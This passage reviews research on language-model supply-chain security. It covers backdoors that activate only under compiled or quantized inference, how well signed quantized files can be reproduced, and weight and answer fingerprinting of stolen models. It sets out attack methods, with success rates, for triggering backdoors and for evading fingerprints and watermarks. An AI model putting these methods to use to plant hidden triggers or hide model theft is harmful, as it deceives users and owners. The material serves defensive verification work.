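Chen and colleagues provide limited evidence about chatbots. Their attack succeeded 99 per cent of the time in their only language tests, but those tests used BERT and RoBERTa, two older and much smaller models, to classify text rather than write answers.

Wang and colleagues tested seven open language models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters. Their backdoor activates only when the prompt contains a trigger and the server runs the model in an optimised mode. With Inductor, it produced the attacker's answer in an average of 85.1 per cent of triggered cases across four tasks. The average was 95.4 per cent with 8-bit quantization and 61.7 per cent with CUDA Graphs, an NVIDIA feature that mainly changes how the computer launches work on the GPU. When they built the attack for Inductor but ran the model in vLLM, a widely used inference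 program, the average fell to 55.3 per cent. An attacker who doesn't know which software the victim uses therefore has a reasonable chance of success but can't count on it.

Some of these averages overstate the attack's effect. Each task had two possible answers, and on the medical task four of the seven original models already gave the attacker's answer at least 80 per cent of the time. The sentiment task is a better guide because six of the original models never gave the attacker's answer. After the attack, those six gave it in 64 to 100 per cent of triggered cases in optimised mode, and in at most 20 per cent in unoptimised mode. The attack does work, but making a model choose one of two answers is much simpler than controlling a long piece of text or code.

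*FloatDoor* (2026) reports a related backdoor in language models that activates only on one target platform. The signed weights would again be identical on every platform.

Further training on clean data may remove such a backdoor. Wang and colleagues found that it cut the attack's success rate to 2 per cent or less. It worked less well on the image classifiers, where Chen and colleagues still measured success rates of 18 and 24 per cent on two models, compared with about 10 per cent by chance. Running the language models at higher numerical precision made the backdoor easier to notice in unoptimised mode, but the attack still succeeded 77 per cent of the time in optimised mode. Further training also changes the weights, so the publisher's signature no longer matches and the operator has to sign the repaired model.

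### Why two honest quantizations can differ

Quantization changes the weights deliberately, and by far more than a compiler's rounding does. The GGUF format used by llama.cpp offers several ways to do it. In the popular Q4_K_M format, the program divides most of the weights into small blocks. It stores each weight as a 4-bit code and gives the block a shared scale, so that, ignoring an offset,

weight ≈ scale × code

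A small change in the scale can also change the stored codes. For example, if a weight is 0.151 and the scale is 0.0200, the nearest code is 8, which gives 0.160. With a scale of 0.0202, the nearest code is 7, which gives 0.1414.

When llama.cpp quantizes a model, it searches for the scale that gives the smallest error, and rounding can decide between two close candidates. The rounding depends partly on how llama.cpp was built. A processor can calculate a × b + c in two steps, rounding after each, or in one fused step, rounding once. The compiler chooses whether to fuse the steps, which is called floating-point contraction.

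Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, quantized the same model on an Apple computer and on an x86 Linux machine. Repeated runs on one machine always gave identical files, but the two machines produced different files for three of the four formats tested. If someone checks a quantized model by repeating the conversion and gets a different hash, somebody might have tampered with the file, or the checker might just be using a different type of computer.

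### How many quantized models can an outsider reproduce?

Liu and Tsai write the conversion as

Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E)

Q is the quantized file and T is the conversion. W is the source weights, θ is the recipe that sets how many bits each part of the model gets, and C is the calibration data, which the program uses to identify the most important weights. M covers the tokenizer, chat template and other details. E is the environment, meaning the tool's release, how it was compiled and on what kind of processor. An outsider who lacks any of these may be unable to reproduce Q.

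They define the Independent Verifiability Rate as

IVR = number of files that an outsider can reproduce bit for bit / number of files evaluated

In August 2026, one study took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, excluded two that had no GGUF weight file, and examined one file from each of the rest. To pass, the publisher had to have disclosed everything needed to repeat the quantization, including the environment. None of the 198 repositories passed.

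The zero partly reflects the GGUF format, which has no standard field for the environment, so no file could have passed on its metadata alone. Liu and Tsai also searched the model cards, the descriptions that publishers write for their models. Nineteen named the llama.cpp release, but none gave the compiler, the processor type or the contraction setting used for quantization. The source weights and any calibration data were available for up to 148 of the 198. The study measured how much publishers disclose, and a file can be reproducible even if nobody has written down how to reproduce it.

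Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories by one publisher. They used the llama.cpp release named on the model card, the publisher's full-precision weights and calibration data, and the standard recipe for each format. Only one of the eight matched.

The missing inputs were the actual recipe and the contraction setting. The standard recipe was not enough because the publisher had stored some parts of the newer models at higher precision. The Q4_K_M version of Qwen3.5-0.8B stores its weights in 335 arrays, called tensors. On the Apple machine's default build, 140 of them matched using only the information on the card. Adding the recipe raised this to 193, and switching off contraction as well made all 335 match.

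With both inputs, seven of the eight files matched on the x86 machine and five on the Apple machine. Two of the Apple failures were due to a single tensor, in which the machines had stored zeros using different codes. The file that failed on both machines came from an older llama.cpp release, whose build also depended on which instructions the builder's processor supported. Liu and Tsai tried six configurations but did not find the right one.

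Seven out of eight can't be taken as an estimate for GGUF files in general, because all four repositories came from a publisher who discloses more than most. Liu and Tsai also compared the weights rather than the hashes of whole files, because the tool writes details such as a local file path into the finished file. They read the recipe from the file they were checking, which is enough to show that the weights follow from the recipe, but a user still has to decide whether the recipe is sensible.

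Calibration data caused a separate problem. Liu and Tsai had used the publisher's calibration file, which records statistics from running the model on sample text. When they ran the same model on the same text themselves, none of the file's 186 entries matched exactly. The typical difference was only about 0.005 per cent, but quantizing with their version changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. A publisher who wants others to check a conversion therefore has to release the calibration file, not just the sample text.

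Most of this is easy to fix for new files. With contraction off, Liu and Tsai's two machines produced identical files in all four formats from the first comparison. They measured quality in only one model, where the loss was too small to distinguish from chance. But llama.cpp did not turn contraction off by default, and a proposal to do so was still open in September 2026.

### Would a near match be good enough?

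A checker could avoid some of this trouble by accepting small differences. Liu and Tsai tested the idea on a model with about 1.5 billion parameters. Switching contraction on or off changed 0.22 per cent of the weights, mostly by tiny amounts. The typical change was about twenty times as large when an attacker moved random weights to the next available code, so a statistical test could usually distinguish the two kinds of change.

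The test was weaker when the checker didn't know where the file came from, because it had to tolerate a wider range of legitimate differences. Up to about two million random changes could then go undetected. Carefully chosen changes were a bigger problem. Liu and Tsai made small edits to the weights for a single word, and the model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". None of their statistical tests flagged the edits.

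Checking a random sample of the file has a different weakness. Suppose the file has N blocks, an attacker has changed m of them, and the checker recomputes k at random. The chance of catching at least one changed block is roughly

P ≈ 1 − (1 − m/N)ᵏ

For a model with 7 billion parameters, Liu and Tsai count about 27 million of the larger blocks that GGUF uses. If an attacker has changed 100 of these blocks, the checker needs to recompute about 810,000, or 3 per cent of the file, for a 95 per cent chance of detection. If only one block has changed, the checker needs to recompute 95 per cent of the file for the same chance, which is almost as much work as recomputing all of it. An exact match is a much better test wherever the conversion allows one.

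### What should the converter sign?

CoSAI separates integrity claims from provenance claims. An integrity claim ties a file's hash to the person who signed it. A provenance claim also covers how that person made the file and what they made it from. The table applies this distinction to four ways of vouching for a conversion.

| Method | What a successful check proves | What attack remains |
|---|---|---|
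| Signing only the source weights | The original files are the ones the publisher signed | The converter, or anyone who handles the converted file, can alter it |
| Signing only the converted file | The named signer published this file, and nobody has changed it since | The signer can add a backdoor during conversion, or start from altered weights |
| Signing a manifest that binds the source, converted file, tool, settings and calibration data | The signer claims that these inputs produced this file; an exact repeat confirms it | Malicious source weights or calibration data; a false claim that nobody checks |
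| Hardware attestation of the conversion | A particular program ran on particular inputs and produced this file, if the hardware is sound | Malicious inputs; a flaw in the approved program; an attack on the hardware |

Signing the converted file protects it against later changes, for example by a download site. Liu and Tsai object that the signature doesn't link the file to the original, since a dishonest converter can sign a backdoored file. Their objection is strong when the converter is a stranger, but much weaker when the original publisher makes and signs the converted file, because the user already has to trust that publisher. Publishers could solve much of the problem by releasing signed versions in the most popular formats, but they can't anticipate every format and GPU, so other people will continue to make conversions.

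For those conversions, Liu and Tsai propose a manifest that covers more than the files and hashes listed in an ordinary model signature. The converter signs a statement covering the hash of the source weights, the recipe, the exact calibration file, the environment and the remaining files, such as the chat template. The statement also needs the hash of the converted file to identify one result.

A dishonest converter could sign a manifest that lists genuine inputs beside a backdoored output, and the signature would be valid. To detect this, somebody has to repeat the conversion and compare the results. Most users won't repeat the conversion, so Liu and Tsai suggest that independent checkers publish signed results in a transparency log. One honest checker is enough to expose a false manifest, as long as the correct output is unique and users consult the log before loading the file.

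There is a precedent in ordinary software, where more than 96 per cent of the packages in one release of Debian, a Linux operating system, produce identical bytes when independent machines rebuild them. By contrast, Liu and Tsai found that none of the AI model signing and provenance specifications they examined required both the calibration data and enough detail about the environment for another person to recreate it. One draft does record a hash of the quantization tool, which identifies the program but doesn't help someone with a different type of processor build an equivalent one.

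The same kind of manifest could cover a compiled engine, with the compiler version, compiler settings and GPU model in place of the quantization recipe. It is less clear whether an outsider could reproduce the engine, because Liu and Tsai tested only llama.cpp's quantization on CPUs. A compiler that times several versions of an operation and keeps the fastest might choose a different one on the next run. Outsiders also can't repeat the conversion if the model's weights are secret.

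### Attesting the conversion with hardware

Hardware attestation could help in these cases. Whoever converts the model runs the conversion tool inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor designed to keep the rest of the machine from interfering. The hardware records which program it loaded and signs a statement about that program and its inputs. If the statement also includes the hash of the output, a user can check the converted file without repeating the conversion or seeing the source weights.

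The user then also has to rely on three assumptions that Liu and Tsai list: that the hardware really isolates the program, that nobody can forge its attestations, and that somebody has already judged the approved program acceptable. Attestation shows that the approved program ran, but not that the program is correct. If its developers slipped a backdoor into the conversion code, the attestation would still be valid, because it would correctly identify the code that ran.

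Liu and Tsai treat attestation as a fallback for conversions that nobody can repeat exactly, but they did not build or test an attestation system. They suggest it may be necessary for quantization methods that run on GPUs, such as GPTQ and AWQ. For llama.cpp's CPU quantization, repeating the conversion requires less trust than attestation, because the checker doesn't have to rely on a chip maker.

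### Malicious weights, converted faithfully

None of these methods helps if the attacker designed the source weights to turn malicious when quantized. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira et al., 2025) describes models that behave normally at full precision and maliciously after quantization to GGUF. The attacker publishes the prepared weights, and even an honest conversion then produces a malicious file. Anyone who repeats the conversion gets the same file, and a hardware attestation of it would also be accurate.

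The compiler backdoors work the same way, because Chen and colleagues used unmodified compilers and put everything malicious in the model. It is uncertain how easily an attacker could do this in practice. Liu and Tsai ran the public code for *Mind the Gap* on a model with half a billion parameters and did not get a working attack, but they describe this as a preliminary run on one small model.

The user's remaining protection is to choose carefully whose source weights to accept and to test the converted model in the form that will run. A signed record of each conversion also helps if a source model turns out to be malicious. An operator can search these records for the source's hash and withdraw every quantized or compiled copy made from it, including renamed copies.

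## How can a copied model be recognised from its weights?

A thief can change a stolen model's file hashes by fine-tuning it, quantizing it, pruning it (removing some of its weights) or storing the weights in a different order. To recognise such a copy, the owner has to measure something that changes little under these modifications but differs clearly between separately trained models.

### What survives when the bytes change

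A layer's weights form grids of numbers called matrices. Multiplying an input by a matrix stretches the input by an amount that depends on its direction. The matrix's singular values are the stretch factors along a particular set of perpendicular directions. In this example, B is A with its rows swapped:

```
A = | 2  1 |      B = | 1  2 |
    | 1  2 |          | 2  1 |
```

A turns (1, 1) into (3, 3), which is three times as long, and leaves (1, −1) unchanged, so its singular values are 3 and 1. A file that contains B instead of A has different bytes and a different hash. But B also turns (1, 1) into (3, 3), and it turns (1, −1) into (−1, 1), which has the same length, so its singular values are also 3 and 1.

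Rescaling does change the singular values. Doubling every number in A changes them from 3 and 1 to 6 and 2. An investigator can correct for this by dividing each list by the square root of the sum of its squares, which turns both (3, 1) and (6, 2) into about (0.95, 0.32). The correction only works if the thief rescaled the whole matrix by the same factor. Doubling just the top row of A gives singular values of about 4.84 and 1.24, which become about (0.97, 0.25) after the correction.

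Fine-tuning adds a small amount to each weight. If E is the matrix of those additions, no singular value of the weight matrix can change by more than the largest singular value of E, so light fine-tuning can't change the singular values much.

### How SELF makes and compares fingerprints

Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025) use these properties in *SELF* to fingerprint language models. They start with two matrices from each attention layer, the query weights W_Q and the key weights W_K, which together determine how strongly each part of the text influences the others.

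A thief can disguise these matrices without changing the model's answers. The order in which a model numbers its internal values is arbitrary, so the thief can renumber them throughout the model, which multiplies both matrices by a reordering matrix P. The thief can also multiply the queries by an invertible matrix C and apply the inverse to the keys, because the two changes cancel when the model multiplies queries by keys. With both disguises, the matrices become

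W_Q → P W_Q C and W_K → P W_K C⁻ᵀ

Here ᵀ means swapping rows and columns, and C⁻ᵀ is the inverse of C with its rows and columns swapped. SELF combines the matrices in two ways:

X = W_Q W_Kᵀ and Y = W_Qᵀ W_K

In X, the two Cs cancel and leave P X Pᵀ, which is X with its rows and columns reordered and has the same singular values. In Y, the Ps cancel and leave Cᵀ Y C⁻ᵀ, which has the same eigenvalues as Y. Eigenvalues are the factors by which a matrix scales inputs whose direction it doesn't change.

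SELF uses the first eight layers, because later training tends to change them less. For each layer it takes the 256 largest singular values of X and the 256 largest eigenvalues of Y, and corrects each list for scale as in the example above. The resulting fingerprint F has 4,096 numbers whatever the size of the model. To compare two models, SELF adds up the absolute differences between their fingerprints:

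d = Σ |F_target − F_suspect|

If d is below 24, SELF classifies the suspect as a derivative of the target. The table shows some of the distances Zhang and colleagues measured.

| Suspect model | Compared with | Relationship | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B in 4-bit form | Llama2-7B | Quantized | 0.02 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama2-7B | Fine-tuned for conversation | 0.8 |
| CodeLlama-7B | Llama2-7B | Trained further on 500 billion tokens | 12.7 |
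| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Trained further on code | 21.0 |
| Sheared-Llama-1.3B-pruned | Llama2-7B | Pruned to 1.3 billion parameters | 23.3 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Llama2-7B | Separate training run | 34.5 |
| OPT-6.7B | Llama2-7B | Separate training run | 108.4 |

Light changes to a model barely alter its fingerprint, while heavy pruning brings it within one point of the threshold. The ten unrelated models were also more than 40 apart from each other.

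### Trying to defeat SELF

Zhang and colleagues tried both disguises on OPT-1.3B. Reordering the whole model moved the fingerprint by 0.005, and applying the C disguise to all eight layers moved it by 0.026. Algebraically, neither disguise should change the fingerprint, so these differences are presumably due to rounding.

They also trained Llama2-7B to move away from its original fingerprint. The distance stayed below 17 even after the model had become much worse at predicting text. In a second attack, they tried to imitate the fingerprint of Qwen2.5-7B. This ruined the model, but its fingerprint was still at a distance of about 6 from Llama2-7B's and 53 from Qwen2.5-7B's.

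These results are encouraging, but the escape attack was fairly weak. It minimised 1/d, so the training signal to increase d weakened as d grew. A patient thief with a better objective might increase d further before the model became useless.

SELF may also be vulnerable to the uneven rescaling in the two-by-two example. Before each attention layer, many language models multiply every internal value by its own learned factor. A thief could double one of these factors and halve the matching row in each matrix that uses the value. This would change the singular values but not the model's answers. Zhang and colleagues did not test this rescaling. An investigator could probably undo it by multiplying the factors into the matrices before taking the fingerprint.

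### Error rates and false accusations

The largest test used LeafBench, a collection of 65 models from seven base models. SELF classified 99.6 per cent of cases correctly, compared with 98.3 per cent for the earlier method HuRef and 89.4 per cent for REEF, also an earlier method. SELF's main error was on a merged model that contained only a little of TinyLlama, and the other methods missed it too.

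The 99.6 per cent accuracy is slightly inflated, because Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold of 24 partly for giving the best accuracy on this benchmark. Accuracy stayed above 99 per cent for thresholds from 22 to 26, so the choice made little difference within that range. Raising the threshold can only add matches, so the lower accuracy above 24 means that SELF began to match unrelated models. Some unrelated models in LeafBench must therefore be less than 34.5 apart, which is the distance between Mistral and Llama2-7B.

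With a threshold that wrongly flags 1 per cent of unrelated models, SELF finds 97.9 per cent of the derivatives, HuRef 88.8 per cent and REEF 62.7 per cent. That false-positive rate is tolerable when an owner already suspects a particular model. It would be a serious problem in a search of Hugging Face, which hosts more than 2 million models, because about 20,000 unrelated ones would be wrongly flagged.

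The accuser may also be dishonest. HuRef and REEF run text through both models, so the accuser can look for text that makes them seem alike. Zhang and colleagues did this to HuRef with a program that repeatedly altered the text and kept the most successful versions. After 100 rounds, the similarity between Llama2-7B and the unrelated Qwen1.5-7B had risen from 28 to 95 per cent. SELF uses no input text, so an accuser can't cheat this way. A court could reduce the risk with the older methods by choosing the text itself.

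### Cisco's kit

Cisco's *Model Provenance Kit* (2026), an open-source tool, combines several simpler measurements. It can compare two models directly or check one model against a database of about 150 base models.

The kit first reads each model's `config.json`, which describes its architecture. If the two descriptions match closely enough, the kit reports a "Confirmed Match" on that basis alone. Otherwise, it compares the weights in five ways.

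| Signal | What the kit compares |
|---|---|
| Embedding Anchor Similarity | The angles between the lists of numbers (embeddings) that represent selected tokens |
| Embedding Norm Distribution | The lengths of the embeddings across the whole vocabulary |
| Norm Layer Fingerprint | The learned factors that rescale internal values between layers |
| Layer Energy Profile | The overall size of the weights in each layer, from first to last |
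| Weight-Value Cosine | The weight values in a sample of corresponding layers |

Each signal i gives a similarity sᵢ, and the kit combines them into a weighted average:

S = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

When Cisco's kit scores a pair of models, it leaves out any signal it can't compute, for example because the models have different numbers of layers. Cisco gave more weight to the signals that best separated related from unrelated pairs. The kit also compares tokenizers but doesn't count them in the score, since unrelated models often share one.

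The metadata shortcut is hard to justify. Cisco points out that a configuration file can't show whether somebody copied the weights or trained them independently. A company that trained its own model from scratch using another developer's published architecture might therefore get a "Confirmed Match" without any comparison of the weights. The kit correctly separated open_llama from Llama-2, which share an architecture but come from different training runs, so the shortcut doesn't wrongly match every such pair. Still, anyone who plans to accuse a rival of copying should rely on the score from the weights.

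Cisco tested its toolkit on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs of models, counting a score of 0.70 or more as a match. According to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage*, the toolkit classified 96.4 per cent of the pairs correctly. Its precision (the share of reported matches that were real) was 98.1 per cent, and it found 94.6 per cent of the related pairs. These figures imply that it missed three related pairs and wrongly matched one unrelated pair, a false-positive rate of about 1.8 per cent.

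Cisco attributes all four errors to extreme changes, such as shrinking a 12-layer model to four layers or rebuilding its vocabulary. This reasonably explains the three missed pairs, but not why two unrelated models matched. The measured accuracy may also be too high, because Cisco chose how much weight to give each signal using a 111-pair benchmark that appears to be the same one it used to measure accuracy.

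Cisco's description of the benchmark doesn't mention a thief who disguises the weights. Reordering a model's internal values wouldn't change the angles, the lengths or the layer sizes, but it would disrupt the Norm Layer Fingerprint. The effect of reordering on the last signal is unclear, because Cisco's announcement describes a direct comparison of weight values, while the kit's documentation describes a comparison of statistics for each layer.

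Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Models don't have passports*, tested the weight score on NVIDIA's Nemotron models, some of which NVIDIA built from Alibaba's Qwen models. They ranked the 184 models in Cisco's catalogue by similarity to each Nemotron model and looked at the 15 closest. For the 22 Nemotron models with Qwen ancestry, Qwen models made up 20.9 per cent of these closest models, compared with 12.0 per cent of the catalogue. The share was 11.9 per cent for models that NVIDIA trained from scratch and zero for those built from Meta's Llama.

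The Qwen ancestry was therefore still detectable after NVIDIA had trained the models further and released them under its own name. About four-fifths of the neighbours were not Qwen models, though some of these may have been other Nemotron models with the same Qwen ancestor. The study found a pattern across a group of models, which is easier than identifying the parent of one suspicious model.

### An attack on high frequencies

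*Rethinking Removal Attack and Fingerprinting Defense for Model Intellectual Property Protection* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack meant to remove ownership evidence from image classifiers with little computation. Many of these models use small filters to detect patterns in a picture. The attacker describes each filter as a sum of slowly and rapidly varying waves, much as the JPEG format does with a photograph. The attacker then overwrites the values for the most rapid third of the waves and converts the result back into weights, which requires no training.

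The attack reduced the accuracy of AlexNet, an older image classifier, only from 88.3 to 87.6 per cent. The scores of four existing fingerprints fell from 100 per cent to between 39 and 52 per cent, and the score of a watermark in the weights fell to 69 per cent. Cheng Zhang and colleagues conclude that the attack defeats these methods, but they call the same fingerprint scores recognition rates in one place and similarities in another. If a score of 47 per cent is a similarity, it may still be well above the score of an unrelated model, and an investigator could lower the threshold for a match. They don't report how unrelated models score with the older fingerprints.

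Their proposed defence takes its fingerprint from the slower waves, mixes it with random numbers generated from the owner's identity, and registers it with a trusted third party. It scored 100 per cent after the attack, as expected, because it does not use the values the attack changes. The more useful result is that it stayed above 97 per cent after pruning and fine-tuning.

An attacker who knew about the defence and changed values at random had to alter 40 per cent of them to bring the score below 50 per cent, which reduced the model's accuracy to 31.7 per cent. A more careful attacker might lower the score with less loss of accuracy. Cheng Zhang and colleagues did not test reordering the filters. Their claim of a very low false-positive rate is based on only two comparisons between separately trained models.

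Neither the attack nor the defence transfers easily to language models. Neighbouring values in an image filter correspond to neighbouring points in a picture, so the rate at which they vary is meaningful. But the order of the rows in an attention matrix is arbitrary, so a thief could turn slow variation into rapid variation by reordering them. Cheng Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method has limited use for models with less spatial or sequential structure.

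### Watermarks placed before a theft

Fingerprinting works on models that are already in circulation, but every unmodified copy of a model has the same fingerprint. An owner who wants to know which copy a thief took has to mark the copies beforehand. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, tested a forensic watermark that records when and where the owner made each copy, for example in which data centre.

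The message is 128 bits long, and an error-correcting code adds spare bits so that the owner can still read it if some are damaged. The owner hides the bits by making tiny changes to randomly chosen weights. Suppose the owner spreads one bit over R = 10,000 weights, raising or lowering each according to a secret pattern by 6 per cent of the weights' typical spread, σ. Nobody could see the change in a single weight. To read the bit, the owner reverses the secret pattern and adds up all 10,000 weights:

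mark = 10,000 × 0.06σ = 600σ

random variation ≈ √10,000 × σ = 100σ

The mark grows in proportion to R, but the random variation grows only with the square root of R, because the variations in different weights partly cancel out.

Brown and colleagues also aligned the mark so that it would conflict as little as possible with later fine-tuning. They marked one layer, which took 0.1 seconds on an A100 GPU once the weights and data were loaded. After fine-tuning on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3 per cent of the raw bits were wrong, and the error-correcting code recovered the whole message.

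The watermark needs few resources, but the evidence that it's robust is limited. CodeLlama's further training used about 400,000 times as many tokens. Brown and colleagues argue that thieves would compress the weights before sending them out, yet they report no test of the watermark after compression. They also say they did not test deliberate removal. The frequency attack damaged an older watermark of the kind they build on, though in a small image classifier.

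A thief with two differently watermarked copies could subtract one from the other to find weights that carry the watermarks. The owner also has to sign each copy separately, because the watermark changes the copy's hash.

### What a match can prove

All these methods require the suspect model's weights, which are easy to get if its developer has published them. Otherwise, SELF assumes that a trusted investigator can temporarily inspect both models, which may require a court order. Without that access, the original model's owner has to look for evidence in the suspect model's answers.

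A fingerprint match also doesn't show which model came first, because the distance from model A to model B is the same as from B to A. Cheng Zhang and colleagues propose using the date the owner registered the fingerprint to settle this. A dated signature in a transparency log could serve the same purpose.

Two models may also match because both companies legally started from the same open model. If the suspect did copy the owner's model, the match doesn't show whether they broke in, bribed an employee or received the file from somebody else. With a forensic watermark, the owner might be able to narrow the search to one server and a particular time, but still wouldn't know who stole the model.

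Cisco's evidence standard, as Chang and colleagues describe it, requires official documentation, verification of the checkpoints or an authoritative third-party analysis to establish that one model came from another. Statistical similarity between weights is not enough, despite the kit's "Confirmed Match" label. A match is a good reason to ask for training records, which an honest developer should be able to produce.

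The absence of a match doesn't prove that a suspect model is independent either. FuseLLM-7B started from the weights of Llama2-7B and then learned from the outputs of two other models, OpenLlama2-7B and MPT-7B. SELF measured a distance of 0.4 from Llama2-7B but 56 and 45 from the other two, well beyond the threshold. If somebody trains a new model on a stolen model's answers, the new model inherits none of its weights, so a weight fingerprint can't detect the copying.

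## Can a stolen model be recognised from its answers alone?

A thief who sells access to a stolen model usually keeps the weights private. The model's owner can send questions through an API (an online interface for programs), as customers do, but sees only the text answers. The thief can also add instructions to a question, refuse to answer it, or edit the model's answer.

A stolen model can sometimes be recognised from its answers alone. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) mentions Llama3-V, a 2024 model derived from MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 without proper credit. Outsiders used Llama3-V's answers to expose the connection, and its developers withdrew it. Someone hosting a stolen model is harder to catch if they expect questions meant to identify it.

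### Finding distinctive questions

An owner can look for questions to which the original model gives unusual answers. Ordinary questions don't work well, because unrelated models often give the same correct answer. In *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026) alter multiple-choice questions until the original model picks an answer it would normally reject.

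Suppose the original model answers B to a question and gives D a probability of only 2 per cent. The owner chooses D as the target. A search program, guided by the model's weights, then tries strings of text in front of the question until one makes the model answer D. The owner asks the altered question several times, keeps it if the answer is stable, and stores it secretly with its target. To test a suspect service, the owner sends 20 such questions and counts the target answers.

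Wu and colleagues measure the strength of each switch using the target's probability, q:

L = log(q / (1 − q))

Γ = min(L with the added text, −L without it)

If Γ is 3, the target has a probability of at most 4.7 per cent without the added text and at least 95.3 per cent with it. A model derived from the original should show much of the same increase. An unrelated model should respond less, since the search never used its weights. However, Wu and colleagues found that the strongest added texts also made unrelated models more likely to produce the target, so they stop the search once Γ reaches a set level.

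The method had a reported average AUC of 0.986 across four original models, compared with 0.913 for the best of three earlier methods. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen derivative gives more target answers than a randomly chosen unrelated model. The score was perfect for three of the originals, so it was about 0.944 for the fourth. These are good results, but each original was tested against only 8 to 11 unrelated models, too few to tell whether the method would wrongly flag one unrelated model in a hundred.

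### How many matches are enough?

Suppose the owner decides in advance that 12 target answers out of 20 count as a match. If a model gives the target answer with probability p each time, and the questions are independent, its chance of reaching the threshold is

P(match) = Σ C(20, k) pᵏ (1 − p)²⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 12 to 20

C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of 20. The probabilities p in this table are invented for illustration.

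| Suspect model | p | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated, guesses at random | 25% | 0.09% |
| Unrelated, but the added text affects it too | 40% | 5.7% |
| Derived from the original | 80% | 99.0% |

An owner who tested 1,000 unrelated services that guessed at random would expect about one false match. If the added text pushed those services towards the targets as in the second row, the owner would expect about 57 false matches. The owner therefore needs to try the questions on known unrelated models before testing suspects. Wu and colleagues recommend this, and warn against adjusting the threshold after seeing the suspects' results.

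The questions may not be independent either. A model that answers D to any confusing input would match every time if all the targets were D. Wu and colleagues reduce this risk by varying the target letters.

### Training secret answers into a model

Owners can teach a model secret question-answer pairs before releasing it. In *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024), an early scheme of this kind, the secret question asks the model to decrypt a particular string, and the secret answer is a particular result. The owner fine-tunes the model on these pairs and on similar questions with random strings, which it learns to decline so that customers don't trigger the fingerprint by accident. The owner can later put the secret questions to any suspect service and check for the secret answers.

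An unrelated model is very unlikely to produce a long secret answer, so a few matches are strong evidence of copying. Later schemes use questions that look more natural. In EditMF, for example, the owner teaches the model about a made-up novel and later asks who the novel's protagonist is.

The owner can also train the model to write with a watermark whenever it discusses a chosen subject or uses a chosen language. For each word (strictly, each token), a secret key marks a fraction γ of the vocabulary as "green" according to the word before it, and the model learns to favour green words. If an answer of L words contains G green ones, the owner computes

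z = (G − γL) / √(γ(1 − γ)L)

With γ = 0.25, the owner would expect about 250 green words in 1,000 words of ordinary text. Finding 300 gives a z-score of about 3.7, which would happen by chance about once in 7,600 tries. The owner can combine evidence from many questions, and no single answer has to match.

### Attacks on ten schemes

Designers usually test fingerprints against ordinary changes such as fine-tuning. Nasery and colleagues instead considered a host who is trying to avoid detection. This host has the model's weights and knows how the fingerprinting scheme works, but doesn't know the secret questions. They also assume the host has no other model of the same quality, because a host with one could use it to rewrite every answer and would have little reason to steal this one.

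Nasery and colleagues found four kinds of weakness in ten schemes. Many owners look for an exact answer, so the host can escape detection by changing that answer slightly. Models tend to be unusually confident when they repeat a memorised answer, which helps the host interfere with those answers and leave most others alone. Questions found by automatic search often look like gibberish, so the host can refuse them. A watermark can leak into answers on other subjects, where the host may learn to recognise it.

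The table gives the share of secret questions that no longer identified the model. For memorised answers, the results are from tests where the owner searched the whole reply or accepted a partial match. Usefulness is the average score on four benchmarks covering instruction following, maths, science and short factual questions.

| Type of fingerprint | Schemes | Questions evaded | Loss of usefulness |
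|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised answers | 6 | 90–100%, except about 70% for EditMF on a Llama model | At most about 10% |
| Questions from an automatic search | 3 | 100% | Almost none |
| Watermarked answers | 1 | 65% | 8% |

The watermark partly survives the attacks by Nasery and colleagues, although they say that the attacks bypass authentication "completely" for all ten schemes. They tested 100 questions and counted an answer as watermarked if it had less than a 1 per cent chance of arising from ordinary text. After the attack, about 35 answers still met that threshold, whereas an unrelated model should produce about one. An owner who combined the answers would still have a very strong case. Nasery and colleagues acknowledge that combining answers would help, but warn that a host who sees many such questions might work out their subject and block it.

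A host with a 95 per cent evasion rate may still be caught. One scheme used 128 secret questions with randomly chosen words as answers, so about six answers would still match at that rate. An unrelated model would be unlikely to produce six matches by chance. The host is much safer at 100 per cent, which the attacks reached against several schemes.

The tests used chat models with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters, not reasoning models or models that use tools. Still, the underlying problem is hard to fix, because training the secret answers less firmly makes them harder for the host to spot but easier for ordinary fine-tuning to erase. *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a host can also suppress memorised answers by combining several models.

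Some newer designs take such hosts into account. *Construction-Driven Injection* (2026), for example, assumes that the host may filter out abnormal questions. Such filtering is a danger for Wu and colleagues' method because the method finds its added text with the same kind of search that made the three schemes in the table easy to block.

### iSeal's secret encoder

*iSeal* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) keeps part of the fingerprint outside the model, where a thief who has the weights can't find it. It assumes a thief who controls the server and can edit the model's answers. The thief can also pass on any secret question revealed in a court case, so that other thieves can train their copies to forget it.

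With iSeal, a registration authority picks a secret key and some ordinary texts. The key determines an encoder, E, which is a small network that scrambles a text x into a code y = E(x). The owner fine-tunes the model to turn y back into x. In a dispute, a judge sends y to the suspect service and concludes that the model is a copy if

similarity(answer, x) > α

where α is a threshold. Small edits to the answer don't matter much, because the judge doesn't require an exact match and the model learns to answer in an error-correcting code. The judge uses a different text in each case, so forgetting one pair shouldn't help the next thief.

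Xiong and colleagues report that iSeal identified its fingerprinted models every time, across 12 language models and more than ten attacks. Its key has 32 hexadecimal digits, which allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities. None of the keys they guessed triggered the fingerprint, including one that was almost correct.

The paper describes the effect on performance as minimal. That is fair for Llama2-13B, whose score on a set of language tasks fell from 60 to 59 per cent, but not for Mistral-7B, whose score fell from 64 to 55 per cent.

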